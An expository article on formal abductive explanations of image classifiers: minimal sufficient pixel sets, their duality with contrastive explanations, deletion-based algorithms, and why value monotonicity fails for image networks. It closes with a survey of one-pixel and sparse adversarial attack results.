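# Abductive explanations of image classifiers: minimal sufficient pixel sets and the failure of monotonicity

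## What it means for a set of pixels to be sufficient

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a type of traffic sign or a kind of insect. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, whose output depends on so many learned numbers that a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why an image got its label. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to find the reason. Its best-known tools include saliency maps, which colour each pixel by an estimate of its importance, and methods that classify many altered copies of an input and fit a simpler model to the results. The explanations these tools produce come with no proof that they are correct. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation of a bank's loan decision that was consistent with both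 a declined application and an approved one.

An abductive explanation of an image's label is a set of pixels that provably guarantees that label. As long as those pixels keep their values, the classifier returns the same label whatever values the other pixels take, and removing any pixel from the set would break this guarantee. Finding such a set can take very little computation or an infeasible amount. The difficulty depends largely on whether the classifier is "monotone", a word that researchers in this area use for two different properties. One holds for every classifier, while the other is a demanding condition that ordinary image classifiers do not meet.

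### Fixing some pixels and freeing the rest

The formal definitions treat a classifier as a function and ignore how it works inside. Each pixel is a *feature*, an input variable with a range of allowed values (such as 0 or 1 in a black-and-white image). The *feature space* $\mathbb{F}$ contains all the images that those ranges permit, most of which look like noise. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to a set of classes. Let $v$ be the image being explained and $c = \kappa(v)$ its class.

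Now pick a set $X$ of pixels, fix them at their values in $v$, and leave the others free. Any assignment of values to the free pixels is a *filling*. The set $X$ is *sufficient* if no filling changes the class:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

A set of pixels $X$ is sufficient if every image $x$ that agrees with $v$ on $X$ has class $c$. The set of all pixels is trivially sufficient, as *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out, because only $v$ agrees with $v$ everywhere. To exclude unnecessary pixels, an *abductive explanation*, or AXp, is defined as a sufficient set that is *subset-minimal*, meaning that none of its proper subsets is sufficient.

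A *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, turns the question round and asks which pixels could change the class if everything else stayed put. It is a subset-minimal set $Y$ for which

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

Marques-Silva reads an AXp as an answer to "Why?" and a CXp as an answer to "Why not?".

A two-pixel classifier illustrates all of this. Let the pixels $a$ and $b$ each take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier is a crude contrast detector that outputs "edge" if $|a-b|$ exceeds 0.5 and "flat" otherwise. The image to be explained is $(0.5, 0.5)$, two mid-grey pixels, which the classifier labels "flat".

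If $a$ is fixed at 0.5, the other pixel can differ from it by at most 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. So $\{a\}$ is sufficient, and by symmetry so is $\{b\}$. The empty set is not sufficient, because it fixes neither pixel and $(0, 1)$ is an edge. The only contrastive explanation is $\{a, b\}$, because changing either pixel alone never produces an edge but changing both can.

| Set | Settles the class when fixed? | Can change the class when free? |
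|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | no | no |
| $\{a\}$ | yes, an AXp | no |
| $\{b\}$ | yes, an AXp | no |
| $\{a,b\}$ | yes, but padded | yes, the only CXp |

These answers are for one image. For the slightly darker image $(0.4, 0.4)$, fixing $a$ still lets $b$ rise to 1, and the difference of 0.6 flips the class. The only AXp for that image is $\{a,b\}$.

Sufficiency also depends on which fillings count. In the earlier example at $(0.5, 0.5)$, if free pixels can move by at most 0.2, the two pixels can differ by no more than 0.4, so the empty set becomes sufficient. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) considers, among other variants, explanations that need to hold only for the instances in a dataset. A claim that some pixels are sufficient therefore means little without specifying the allowed fillings. Without a qualifier, the term AXp refers to the strictest choice,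 which allows every filling in the feature space.

That choice gives a very strong guarantee on real images too. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) computes explanations for a small convolutional network (one that sweeps filters across the image) that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16×16 black-and-white scans with 98.74% accuracy. For one correctly classified zero, the shortest explanation consists of three white pixels. The other 253 pixels can take any of $2^{253}$ combinations of values and the network still returns "zero". The network therefore returns "zero" even when those pixels are filled in to make the image look like a one, and the paper includes an example. An AXp is a true statement about the function $\kappa$, but it may have little to do with what makes a zero look like a zero. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based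 Networks* (2025) similarly describes a bare subset of pixels as a correct explanation whose interpretability is questionable.

### Where the idea came from

Abductive explanations (AXps) are based on the *prime implicant*, a concept logicians had long before anyone wanted to explain a neural network. A prime implicant of a yes/no function is a combination of input values that forces the answer "yes", but no longer does if any one of the values is removed. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes an AXp as a prime implicant for the class, with the added condition that its values match those of the actual input.

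Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced prime implicants as explanations of classifiers, calling them "PI-explanations". They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that makes the explanations easier to compute but can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018; AAAI 2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, instead wrote the classifier as a set of constraints and used a general-purpose solver to check whether a set of feature values entails the class. They focused on neural networks. These explanations are called abductive because abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the class and the hypotheses are the pixel values.

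The terminology is not settled. A sufficient set that need not be minimal is usually called a "weak AXp", as in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). But *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for the explanation library PyXAI, uses "abductive explanation" for any sufficient set, minimal or not, and "sufficient reason" for a subset-minimal one.

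### Minimal does not mean smallest

A subset-minimal explanation has no redundant pixels, but a completely different sufficient set may have fewer pixels. A *smallest* (or cardinality-minimal) explanation is a sufficient set with the fewest pixels possible. Both AXps in the contrast detector have one pixel, so both are also smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives an example where the two notions differ, the function $x_1 \lor (x_2 \land x_3)$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. Fixing $x_1$ alone determines the output. Fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together also determines it, but fixing only one of them does not. Both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are therefore AXps, but only $\{x_1\}$ is smallest.

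One input can have many AXps. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its prediction for one Republican has 30 AXps, and the two shortest use nine votes each. A feature's absence from one AXp is therefore not evidence that the feature is unimportant. In the contrast detector, $b$ is missing from the AXp $\{a\}$, but $\{b\}$ is also an AXp. Marques-Silva suggests that two explanations can disagree because both are AXps.

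### Every explanation blocks every change

The only CXp of the contrast detector, $\{a,b\}$, shares a pixel with each AXp, as every CXp must. Suppose some AXp $X$ and some CXp $Y$ had no pixel in common. Since $Y$ is a CXp, some image differs from $v$ only inside $Y$ and has another class. That image agrees with $v$ on all of $X$, so it must have class $c$ because $X$ is sufficient, which is a contradiction.

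The converse also holds. Suppose a set $X$ shares a pixel with every CXp but is not sufficient. Then some filling changes the class, and the pixels it alters contain a CXp that lies entirely outside $X$, which contradicts the assumption. So the sufficient sets are exactly those that share a pixel with every CXp.

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. They built on Raymond Reiter's 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems. For the contrast detector, the minimal hitting sets of the single set $\{a,b\}$ are $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, and the only minimal hitting set of the collection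 containing $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ is $\{a,b\}$.

Marques-Silva gives an example with the opposite pattern. A decision tree classifies tic-tac-toe boards using only whether x occupies each of five squares. On one board, x holds the top-right and bottom-right corners and none of the other three squares. The tree tests all five squares to classify this board, but the only AXp is the pair of corners. Changing either corner alone changes the class, so each corner is a CXp.

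The duality implies that any image the network labels "one" must differ from the original scan of the handwritten zero in at least one of those three white pixels.

### Freeing pixels one at a time

Adding pixels to a sufficient set cannot spoil it. The proof takes two lines:

- Let $X$ be sufficient and let $X'$ contain $X$.
- Any image that agrees with $v$ on $X'$ also agrees with $v$ on $X$, and so it has class $c$.

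We call this the *superset property*. The proof assumes nothing about $\kappa$, which could be a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table of random labels. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives the same argument and concludes that sufficiency is "monotone", using the word in the first of its two senses.

The superset property makes minimality easy to check. A set of $k$ pixels has $2^k - 1$ proper subsets, any of which might be sufficient, but it is enough to check the $k$ subsets formed by removing a single pixel. Every proper subset is contained in one of these, so if any proper subset were sufficient, at least one of these would be too.

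It also justifies a very simple procedure, the *deletion algorithm*:

1. Start with $W$ equal to the set of all pixels.
2. Take the next pixel $i$ and test whether $W$ without $i$ is still sufficient.
3. If it is, drop $i$ from $W$ for good. If not, keep $i$ for good.
4. When every pixel has had its turn, return $W$.

An image with $n$ pixels takes $n$ sufficiency tests. One pass is enough because a pixel that was needed when the algorithm tested it is still needed after later deletions. When the algorithm tested a pixel $i$ that it kept, the working set contained the final set. If the final set without $i$ were sufficient, then by the superset property the working set without $i$ would also have been sufficient, and the algorithm would have dropped $i$. So every pixel in the final set is needed. For other notions of sufficiency, such as replacing all free pixels with one masking colour,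 this argument requires a separate proof of the superset property.

On the contrast detector, the algorithm starts with $\{a,b\}$. It tries to free $a$, finds that $\{b\}$ is sufficient, and drops $a$. It then tries to free $b$, finds that the empty set is not sufficient, and keeps $b$, so it returns $\{b\}$. Trying $b$ first gives $\{a\}$ instead. The order in which the algorithm tries the pixels determines which AXp it returns, and the procedure does not favour a smallest one.

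Marques-Silva traces the method to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and adds that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the same greedy remove-and-verify loop as the typical way to get provable explanations of neural networks.

The deletion algorithm spends most of its time on the sufficiency test inside its loop. It is called "linear" because of the number of tests it runs, which doesn't account for how long each one takes. To show that a set is sufficient, a solver has to prove that no image in the feature space agrees with $v$ on the set but has a different class. Even the simpler question of whether a neural network ever outputs a given class is NP-complete, according to Marques-Silva, so no known method answers it efficiently in all cases.

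Finding a smallest explanation is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues do it with hitting sets:

1. Propose a smallest set that hits every change of class found so far.
2. Test whether the proposed set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
3. If not, the solver returns an image with a different class. Add the pixels that this image altered to the collection of sets to hit, and go back to step 1.

On the contrast detector, the first proposal is the empty set. The solver returns an edge such as $(0,1)$, which alters both pixels. The next proposal is $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$, and either one passes. The set that passes is a smallest sufficient set, because every sufficient set must hit all the recorded changes and each proposal is a smallest set that does. In the worst case, though, the loop runs an exponential number of times. For neural networks in general, finding a smallest sufficient set is hard for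 $\Sigma_2^P$, a class one level above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a set such that for every filling...". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* notes an exception for simple neural additive models, in which features do not interact and a linear number of queries is enough to find a smallest explanation. Pixels in an image classifier do interact. Even in the contrast detector, the effect of brightening $a$ depends on $b$.

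### The other monotonicity

The second use of the word concerns the classifier. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, put the classes in a fixed order, $c_1 \preccurlyeq c_2 \preccurlyeq \dots \preccurlyeq c_M$, and write $x \le y$ when no feature has a higher value in $x$ than in $y$. A classifier is monotonic if

$$x \le y \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) \preccurlyeq \kappa(y)$$

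This is *value monotonicity*. For an image, it means that brightening any number of pixels by any amount never moves the class down the order.

The contrast detector does not satisfy value monotonicity. It classifies the image $(0,0)$ as flat, $(0,1)$ as an edge and $(1,1)$ as flat. Each step brightens one pixel, but the class changes and then changes back, so the detector is not monotone under either ordering of the two classes. Adding a pixel to a sufficient set still leaves it sufficient, as it does for every classifier, because this superset property compares sets of pixels by inclusion rather than images by brightness.

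Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that takes two integers and returns class 2 if both are zero or less, and class 1 otherwise. At the input $(3,2)$, fixing either number alone guarantees class 1, so there are two AXps with one feature each and one CXp with both, as with the two grey pixels. But this model is value monotone when class 2 is ranked below class 1, because raising a number can only change the output from 2 to 1. So two classifiers can have matching explanations at the given inputs even though only one is value monotone.

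Like the contrast detector, the network for handwritten zeros and ones is not value monotone. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* sorts the network's pixels by how turning them from black to white can change the label. Most pixels can change it in only one direction or are never used. The rest can change it in either direction, depending on the other pixels, and one such pixel is enough to rule out value monotonicity under any order.

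Value monotonicity makes sufficiency quick to test, with two runs of the classifier per feature and no solver. Without it, the deletion algorithm still returns an AXp, provided that something can carry out the sufficiency tests. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) states that abductive explanations require a monotonic or linear model to be effectively computable, and therefore do not suit image classifiers. This has some force as a point about the computation needed for large networks, but it is too strong as a general requirement. Shih and colleagues counted all 30 explanations of one Republican's record for a voting classifier that they say is not monotone, and the three white pixels also come from a network without value monotonicity. Both systems are small, however, and the researchers first had to compile each classifier into a form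 that makes exhaustive reasoning possible.

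## A grading formula and a contrast detector: what value monotonicity makes easy

For value-monotone classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues built a version of the deletion algorithm called findAXp, which replaces the solver with two runs of the classifier. It requires the lowest and highest value each feature can take, but otherwise uses only the classes the classifier returns, not its internals.

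### The darkest and the brightest filling

Fix some pixels of an image $v$ and free the others. One filling makes every free pixel as dark as possible, and another makes every free pixel as bright as possible. Call the two resulting images $v_L$ and $v_U$. Every image that agrees with $v$ on the fixed pixels lies between them, meaning that none of its pixels is darker than in $v_L$ or brighter than in $v_U$. Proposition 1 of the paper covers all of these images at once. If $\kappa(v_L) = \kappa(v_U)$, then

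$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad [v_L \le x \le v_U] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

This holds because, for any $x$ between the two images, value monotonicity gives $\kappa(v_L) \preccurlyeq \kappa(x) \preccurlyeq \kappa(v_U)$. If the two outer classes are the same, $\kappa(x)$ must be that class too. The original image $v$ also lies between $v_L$ and $v_U$, so the shared class is $c$.

If $v_L$ and $v_U$ have different classes, the fixed pixels are not sufficient, because both points agree with $v$ on those pixels and at most one can have class $c$. This half of the argument doesn't use monotonicity, so it holds for every classifier.

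The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set $v_L$ and $v_U$ both equal to $v$, so that every feature starts out fixed.
2. Take the next feature. Lower it to its minimum in $v_L$ and raise it to its maximum in $v_U$.
3. Run the classifier on both points. If the classes agree, leave the feature free. If they differ, put its original value back in both points and add it to the explanation.
4. After the last feature, return the explanation.

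This is the deletion algorithm with a particular sufficiency test, so the earlier proof that one pass gives a subset-minimal set still applies. The algorithm runs the classifier twice per feature, which takes $O(N \times T)$ time for $N$ features and a classifier that takes time $T$ per run. A 16×16 image would need 512 runs, although there are $2^{256}$ possible black-and-white images of that size. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many values each feature can take, so a continuous grey scale needs no more runs than black and white.

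### A student with an A

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate findAXp with a formula for student grades. A student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz ($Q$), an exam ($X$), homework ($H$) and an optional research project ($R$). The final score is

$$S = \max(0.3\,Q + 0.6\,X + 0.1\,H,\; R)$$

A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. Anything lower is an F. Raising a mark never lowers the grade, so the formula is value monotone.

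The student in the example has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A. The table shows the algorithm trying to free each mark in turn.

| Mark to free | Lowest point $(Q,X,H,R)$ | Highest point $(Q,X,H,R)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0): 6.5, C | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | keep |
| exam | (10, 0, 5, 0): 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | keep |
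| homework | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 0): 10, A | free |
| project | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10): 10, A | free |

Once the homework mark is free, it stays at 0 in the lowest point and at 10 in the highest point for the rest of the run. The result is {quiz, exam}. Full marks on those two guarantee a score of at least 9, which is just enough for an A. Since A is the top grade, the highest point could never have changed this student's grade. It could change the grade of a student with a B, because a good enough project would raise it to an A.

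This student has only one AXp. When an input has several, the one findAXp returns depends on the order in which it tries the features, as with the deletion algorithm in general. For example, the function $x_1 \lor (x_2 \land x_3)$ from *Unifying Formal Explanations* is value monotone. At $(1,1,1)$, findAXp returns the larger explanation $\{x_2, x_3\}$ if it tries $x_1$ first and $\{x_1\}$ if it tries $x_2$ first.

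Some questions about explanations remain hard even with value monotonicity. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier with $N$ features has more than $N/2$ AXps for a given input. To list all the explanations, they call a solver once for each AXp or CXp and once more to confirm that none is left. The student with the A has one AXp and two CXps (the quiz alone and the exam alone), so the list takes four calls.

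Finding a single explanation takes far fewer classifier calls with this method. The same paper compares its implementation, MonoXP, with Anchor, a popular tool that samples altered inputs to look for features that seem to settle the class. On a bankruptcy dataset, Anchor called the classifier 1,217 times and MonoXP 24 times. Anchor's explanation was wrong for 64.1% of the 39 instances, meaning that some input satisfied the explanation but got a different class. On a subset of a diabetes dataset, Anchor made 2,967 calls and MonoXP made 16, and Anchor was wrong for 18.8% of 69 instances. Both datasets are small tables of numbers, and the classifiers satisfy value monotonicity, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on images.

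### The same algorithm on two grey pixels

The contrast detector outputs "edge" if $|a-b|$ exceeds 0.5 and "flat" otherwise. Here is findAXp on the image $(0.5, 0.5)$, which the detector labels flat:

| Pixel to free | Darkest filling | Brightest filling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0, 0.5): flat | (1, 0.5): flat | free |
| $b$ | (0, 0): flat | (1, 1): flat | free |

The algorithm returns the empty set, which would be correct only if the detector labeled every image flat, but it labels $(0,1)$ an edge. The true AXps are $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$.

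The possible images form a square, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other. The black image $(0,0)$ and the white image $(1,1)$ sit at opposite corners, and both are flat because their pixels match. The edges fill two triangles at the other two corners, which together cover a quarter of the square. Every edge lies between black and white in brightness, so a monotone classifier would have to give it a class between those of the black and white images. Since both of those are flat, it would have to classify every edge as flat, so the contrast detector is not monotone.

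The first decision in the table was correct because $\{b\}$ is sufficient, but the two runs did not prove that it is. The algorithm's only error was freeing $b$ as well.

The algorithm can make a mistake only when the two fillings get the same class and it frees the pixel. If they get different classes, it is right to keep the pixel, whatever the classifier. So on a classifier that isn't monotone, findAXp returns either an AXp or a set that is not sufficient, and the run doesn't show which. At $(0.4, 0.4)$ it happens to return the correct answer, $\{a,b\}$, because the filling $(1, 0.4)$ is an edge. If the detector's threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.7, findAXp returns the empty set there too, even though $(0,1)$ is still an edge.

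Checking all four corners of the square would have exposed the mistake. But the number of corners doubles with each free pixel, so this soon becomes as impractical as trying every black-and-white image. With grey pixels, checking the corners is also unreliable. For example, a one-pixel classifier that outputs "grey" for values from 0.4 to 0.6 and "extreme" for all others gives "extreme" at both ends of the scale, so checking only the ends would miss the values in the middle that change the class.

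findAXp still fails if the classes are reordered, because brightening the black image one pixel at a time takes the class from flat to edge and back to flat. Reversing the scale of $a$, so that a higher value means a darker pixel, doesn't help either, because the class then goes from edge to flat and back to edge as the two values rise.

The same reasoning applies with any number of classes. Suppose that raising feature values can lead from class $c$ to class $d$, and that raising them further, or from another starting point, can lead from $d$ back to $c$. Then $c$ would have to rank both below and above $d$. Longer loops through several classes also rule out a suitable order. If there are no loops, one can always rank the classes so that every possible change goes upwards.

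### An explanation still exists, but the test is no longer cheap

The definition of an AXp doesn't use any order on pixel values or classes, so it applies unchanged to the contrast detector. Every image still has an AXp, because the deletion algorithm can always start from the full set of pixels.

The detector lacks only the two-run test. This hardly matters with two pixels, where a little algebra settles every case, but it matters a great deal with hundreds, and choosing test images more cleverly can't make up for it in general. If a classifier returns "flat" for every black-and-white image except one, a method that can only run the classifier may have to try every filling before it finds the exception. A sufficiency test that is both fast and correct therefore has to use some knowledge about the classifier, such as value monotonicity or details of its internal structure.

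In *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) consider families of two-class classifiers that are closed under fixing features, which means that fixing some features of a classifier gives another classifier in the same family. They show that, for such a family, one AXp for a positive decision can be found in polynomial time if and only if one can test in polynomial time whether a classifier outputs "positive" on every input.

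The deletion algorithm gives one direction, since the test shows whether the chosen features are sufficient once they are fixed. For the other direction, suppose we have a fast way to find AXps and want to know whether a classifier always outputs "positive". We run the classifier on any input. If the output is negative, the answer is no. If it is positive, we find an AXp for that input. The empty set is an AXp exactly when the class never changes, and it is then the only one, so the answer is yes exactly when the AXp we find is empty. Any fast way of finding AXps therefore provides a fast test, so finding them quickly requires one.

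### Other models with shortcuts

Several kinds of model have a fast test for sufficiency even though they aren't monotone. Many classifiers compute a score $f(x)$ and output "positive" if it exceeds a threshold $t$. A set of features is then sufficient for a positive decision exactly when the lowest score over all fillings of the other features is above $t$, so we only need to find the filling that minimizes $f$.

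For a monotone score, the worst filling sets every free feature to its minimum. For a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the features, it sets each free feature to its minimum if the weight is positive and to its maximum if the weight is negative. A linear classifier with weights of both signs fails value monotonicity on the original scales, but its worst filling is just as easy to find. We can find the worst filling in much the same way for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a separate contribution from each feature.

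Cooper and Marques-Silva also cover submodular scores. A score is *submodular* if, for any two images $x$ and $y$,

$$f(\min(x,y)) + f(\max(x,y)) \le f(x) + f(y)$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken pixel by pixel. Efficient algorithms exist for finding the lowest value of such a function when each pixel has finitely many grey levels. Finding the highest value is NP-hard in general. As a result, positive decisions of these classifiers are easy to explain and negative ones can be hard.

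The contrast detector belongs to this family, with $|a-b|$ as its score and "edge" as the positive class. The scores of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ add up to 2, while those of their pixelwise minimum $(0,0)$ and maximum $(1,1)$ add up to 0. So in larger classifiers with submodular scores, only "edge" decisions are guaranteed fast explanations. The image $(0.5,0.5)$ falls in the harder "flat" class, and a proof that it must stay flat has to consider the highest contrast that any filling of the free pixels can produce.

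Marques-Silva describes a different shortcut for decision trees. Each path that ends in another class gets a list of the features whose values in the input conflict with that path. A set of features is sufficient if it contains at least one feature from each list, because it then blocks every path to another class. In the tic-tac-toe tree mentioned earlier, three paths lead to the other class. One list contains only the first of the two corners that x holds, another contains only the second corner, and the third contains one of those corners and another square. The two corners together block all three paths.

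*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) extended the polynomial-time result from trees to decision graphs, in which branches can merge. *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2022) extended it to classifiers written as logical formulas in which the parts joined by "and" share no variables and the parts joined by "or" can't be true together. One could translate other classifiers into this form, but Marques-Silva warns that the translated formula can be exponentially larger, and often is.

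Explanations are easy to find for decision trees, even those that are not monotonic. Marques-Silva and colleagues conjectured that full monotonicity is necessary for tractable explanations, but this can hold at most for methods that treat the classifier as a black box. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* claims that only monotonic or linear models allow effective computation, and decision trees are a counterexample to this as well.

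Some models are hard to explain in theory but manageable in practice. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) put decision lists, random forests and other tree ensembles in this group. They report that formal explanation does not scale to neural networks, and in the same year Marques-Silva put the practical limit at a few tens of neurons. Most image classifiers are neural networks, so the shortcuts above do little to help explain them.

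### Classes without an order

Value monotonicity suits problems in which both the features and the classes run from worse to better. In grading, for example, better marks should not lead to a worse grade. Cooper and Marques-Silva give fairness as a reason to want the property, since a monotone model will not favour a less qualified candidate over a more qualified one. There seems little reason to want it for photographs, because a brighter pixel isn't better than a darker one and a stop sign doesn't rank above or below a speed-limit sign.

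The definition requires only that some order of the classes works, but there is very little freedom in choosing that order. The all-black image is at least as dark as every other image at every pixel, so its class must come first. Likewise, the all-white image's class must come last. If a classifier gives both images the same label, Proposition 1 applies to the entire feature space, and a monotone classifier would have to give every image that label.

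Changes in exposure cause a more general problem. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has two prints, a dark one with all its pixel values between 0 and 0.3 and a washed-out one with all of them between 0.7 and 1. A photograph of a speed-limit sign is printed in middling greys, with all values between 0.3 and 0.7. Every pixel of the speed-limit print is at least as bright as the same pixel in the dark print and no brighter than in the washed-out one. A value-monotone classifier that labels both stop-sign prints "stop" must therefore also label the speed-limit sign "stop".

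No order of the classes avoids this, and the same construction works for any two kinds of object. A classifier that recognises both objects in such prints therefore cannot be value monotone. A trained network might fail to recognise objects in prints with so little contrast, however, so the argument covers only classifiers that cope well with differences in exposure. It does not show how actual networks violate value monotonicity.

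## One changed pixel or patch: how trained image classifiers break value monotonicity

Changing a single pixel of a photograph can change the label a neural network gives it. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of such attacks and traces the first deliberate ones to 2017. Monotone classifiers can also change class when one input changes. In the grading formula, for example, a good enough project turns a B into an A. A changed label therefore does not show that a network lacks value monotonicity.

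### Two flips that no order allows

We can draw an arrow from class A to class B whenever brightening some image of class A can produce an image of class B. If there are arrows in both directions between A and B, then, as with the contrast detector, no order of the classes makes the classifier monotone, even if the arrows come from different images and different pixels.

A two-class classifier breaks value monotonicity if one image of class A changes to class B when brightened and one changes to B when darkened. Reversing the darkening gives a brightening that changes the class from B to A.

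A changed pixel or patch can show that a classifier breaks value monotonicity only if all the values that change move in the same direction. Turning a grey pixel pure red raises its red value and lowers its green and blue ones, so neither image is at least as bright as the other at every value, and value monotonicity allows the two images to have any labels. The same is true of a patch that raises some values and lowers others. For example, a classifier that outputs "light" when $a+b$ exceeds 0.8 is monotone, but its label changes when $(0.2, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.9, 0.1)$.

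A pair of class flips can easily be mistaken for a violation of monotonicity. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use a handwritten white "2" on a black background to illustrate why a network might need particular pixels. Removing the white pixels at the bottom may turn the 2 into a 7, and adding white to the background may turn it into a 0 or a 3. Adding white can therefore change a 7 to a 2 and a 2 to a 3, and both changes are consistent with monotonicity if the classes are ordered 7, 2, 3.

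In a loop, the predicted digit changes and then returns. For example, a column of nine white pixels is a thin 1. Adding eleven white pixels to form a ring three pixels wide turns it into a narrow 0, and filling the seven black pixels inside the ring turns that into a thick 1. Both steps only brighten the image, so a classifier that reads these shapes as 1, 0 and 1 cannot be value monotone.

The small trained network that classifies zeros and ones provably violates value monotonicity, but the proof covers all possible images, most of which look like noise.

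### Filters with weights of both signs

The contrast detector is easy to write as a neural network. Its units apply the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which many image networks use:

$$|a-b| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Each unit gives one pixel the weight $+1$ and the other $-1$. Brightening $a$ raises the contrast if $a$ is the brighter pixel and lowers it otherwise. Image networks learn thousands of filters with both positive and negative weights, because an outline is a difference in brightness. Negative weights also mean that white in the wrong place can lower a digit's score. The explanation Wu and colleagues' system computed for the 2 contains black background pixels as well as white strokes.

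If all of a network's weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, brightening a pixel can't lower any output. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) describes neurons in such a network as able only to add evidence for a class. A network with negative weights can still be monotone. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ has a negative weight, but it equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and so never falls as $a$ rises. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) reports trained networks that are provably monotone even though the weights along some paths from input to output have a negative product. Negative weights in an image classifier are therefore a reason to suspect a violation of monotonicity, but they don't prove one.

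### What attacks on pixels and patches measure

The early one-pixel attacks succeeded on up to 68% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. They succeeded on around 16% of images from ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Morshed and colleagues caution that the studies' set-ups differ too much to rank the studies, and that nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks.

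*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a stronger attack that can change more pixels. The attack starts with a random set of pixels in random colours and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It chooses swaps using the network's gradient, which estimates how small changes in each pixel affect the output, and keeps a swap only if it actually brings the image closer to another label. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with 50,176 pixels, that the network labelled correctly both before the attack and after up to 10,000 steps of it.

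| Network | 20 pixels changed | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| XCiT-S12, trained to resist small changes | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, changing five pixels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.0%. Networks trained against sparse attacks did much better, and the best of them kept 58.0% accuracy with 20 pixels changed.

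These success rates don't establish whether the networks are monotone, because the attack pushes each colour value of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum separately, and so usually mixes brightening with darkening. The same work includes a more informative measurement of how often the sign of the gradient identifies the most damaging of a pixel's eight extreme colours. It would do so every time if raising a colour value always moved the network's score in one direction. On the ImageNet networks it did so in 15–23% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The score is the true class's lead over its nearest rival, which can rise and then fall even in a monotone classifier if the true class sits in the middle of the order. Still, a result so close to guessing is hard to reconcile with brightness acting in fixed directions.

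One of the medical studies in Morshed and colleagues' review comes close to testing value monotonicity directly. In a classifier that labels tissue images as "mitosis" (dividing cells) or "normal", single-pixel changes cut the confidence in mitosis from 0.96 to 0.10. The common attack colours were yellow, white and black. A white pixel raises all three colour values and a black one lowers them, so if both can turn "mitosis" into "normal", the classifier violates value monotonicity. The review doesn't match the colours to the direction of the attack, so it leaves open whether both can.

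*SPOOF* (2025) also used sparse pixel edits, but to make meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. It succeeded consistently, and it needed substantially fewer queries to fool the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than to fool convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and learn how the patches relate. Such an attack is little evidence for or against monotonicity, even if it starts from an all-black image so that the direction of change is known. Comparing the final image with the black one shows only that the black image's class must come before the final image's class, and a monotone order would put the black image's class first anyway.

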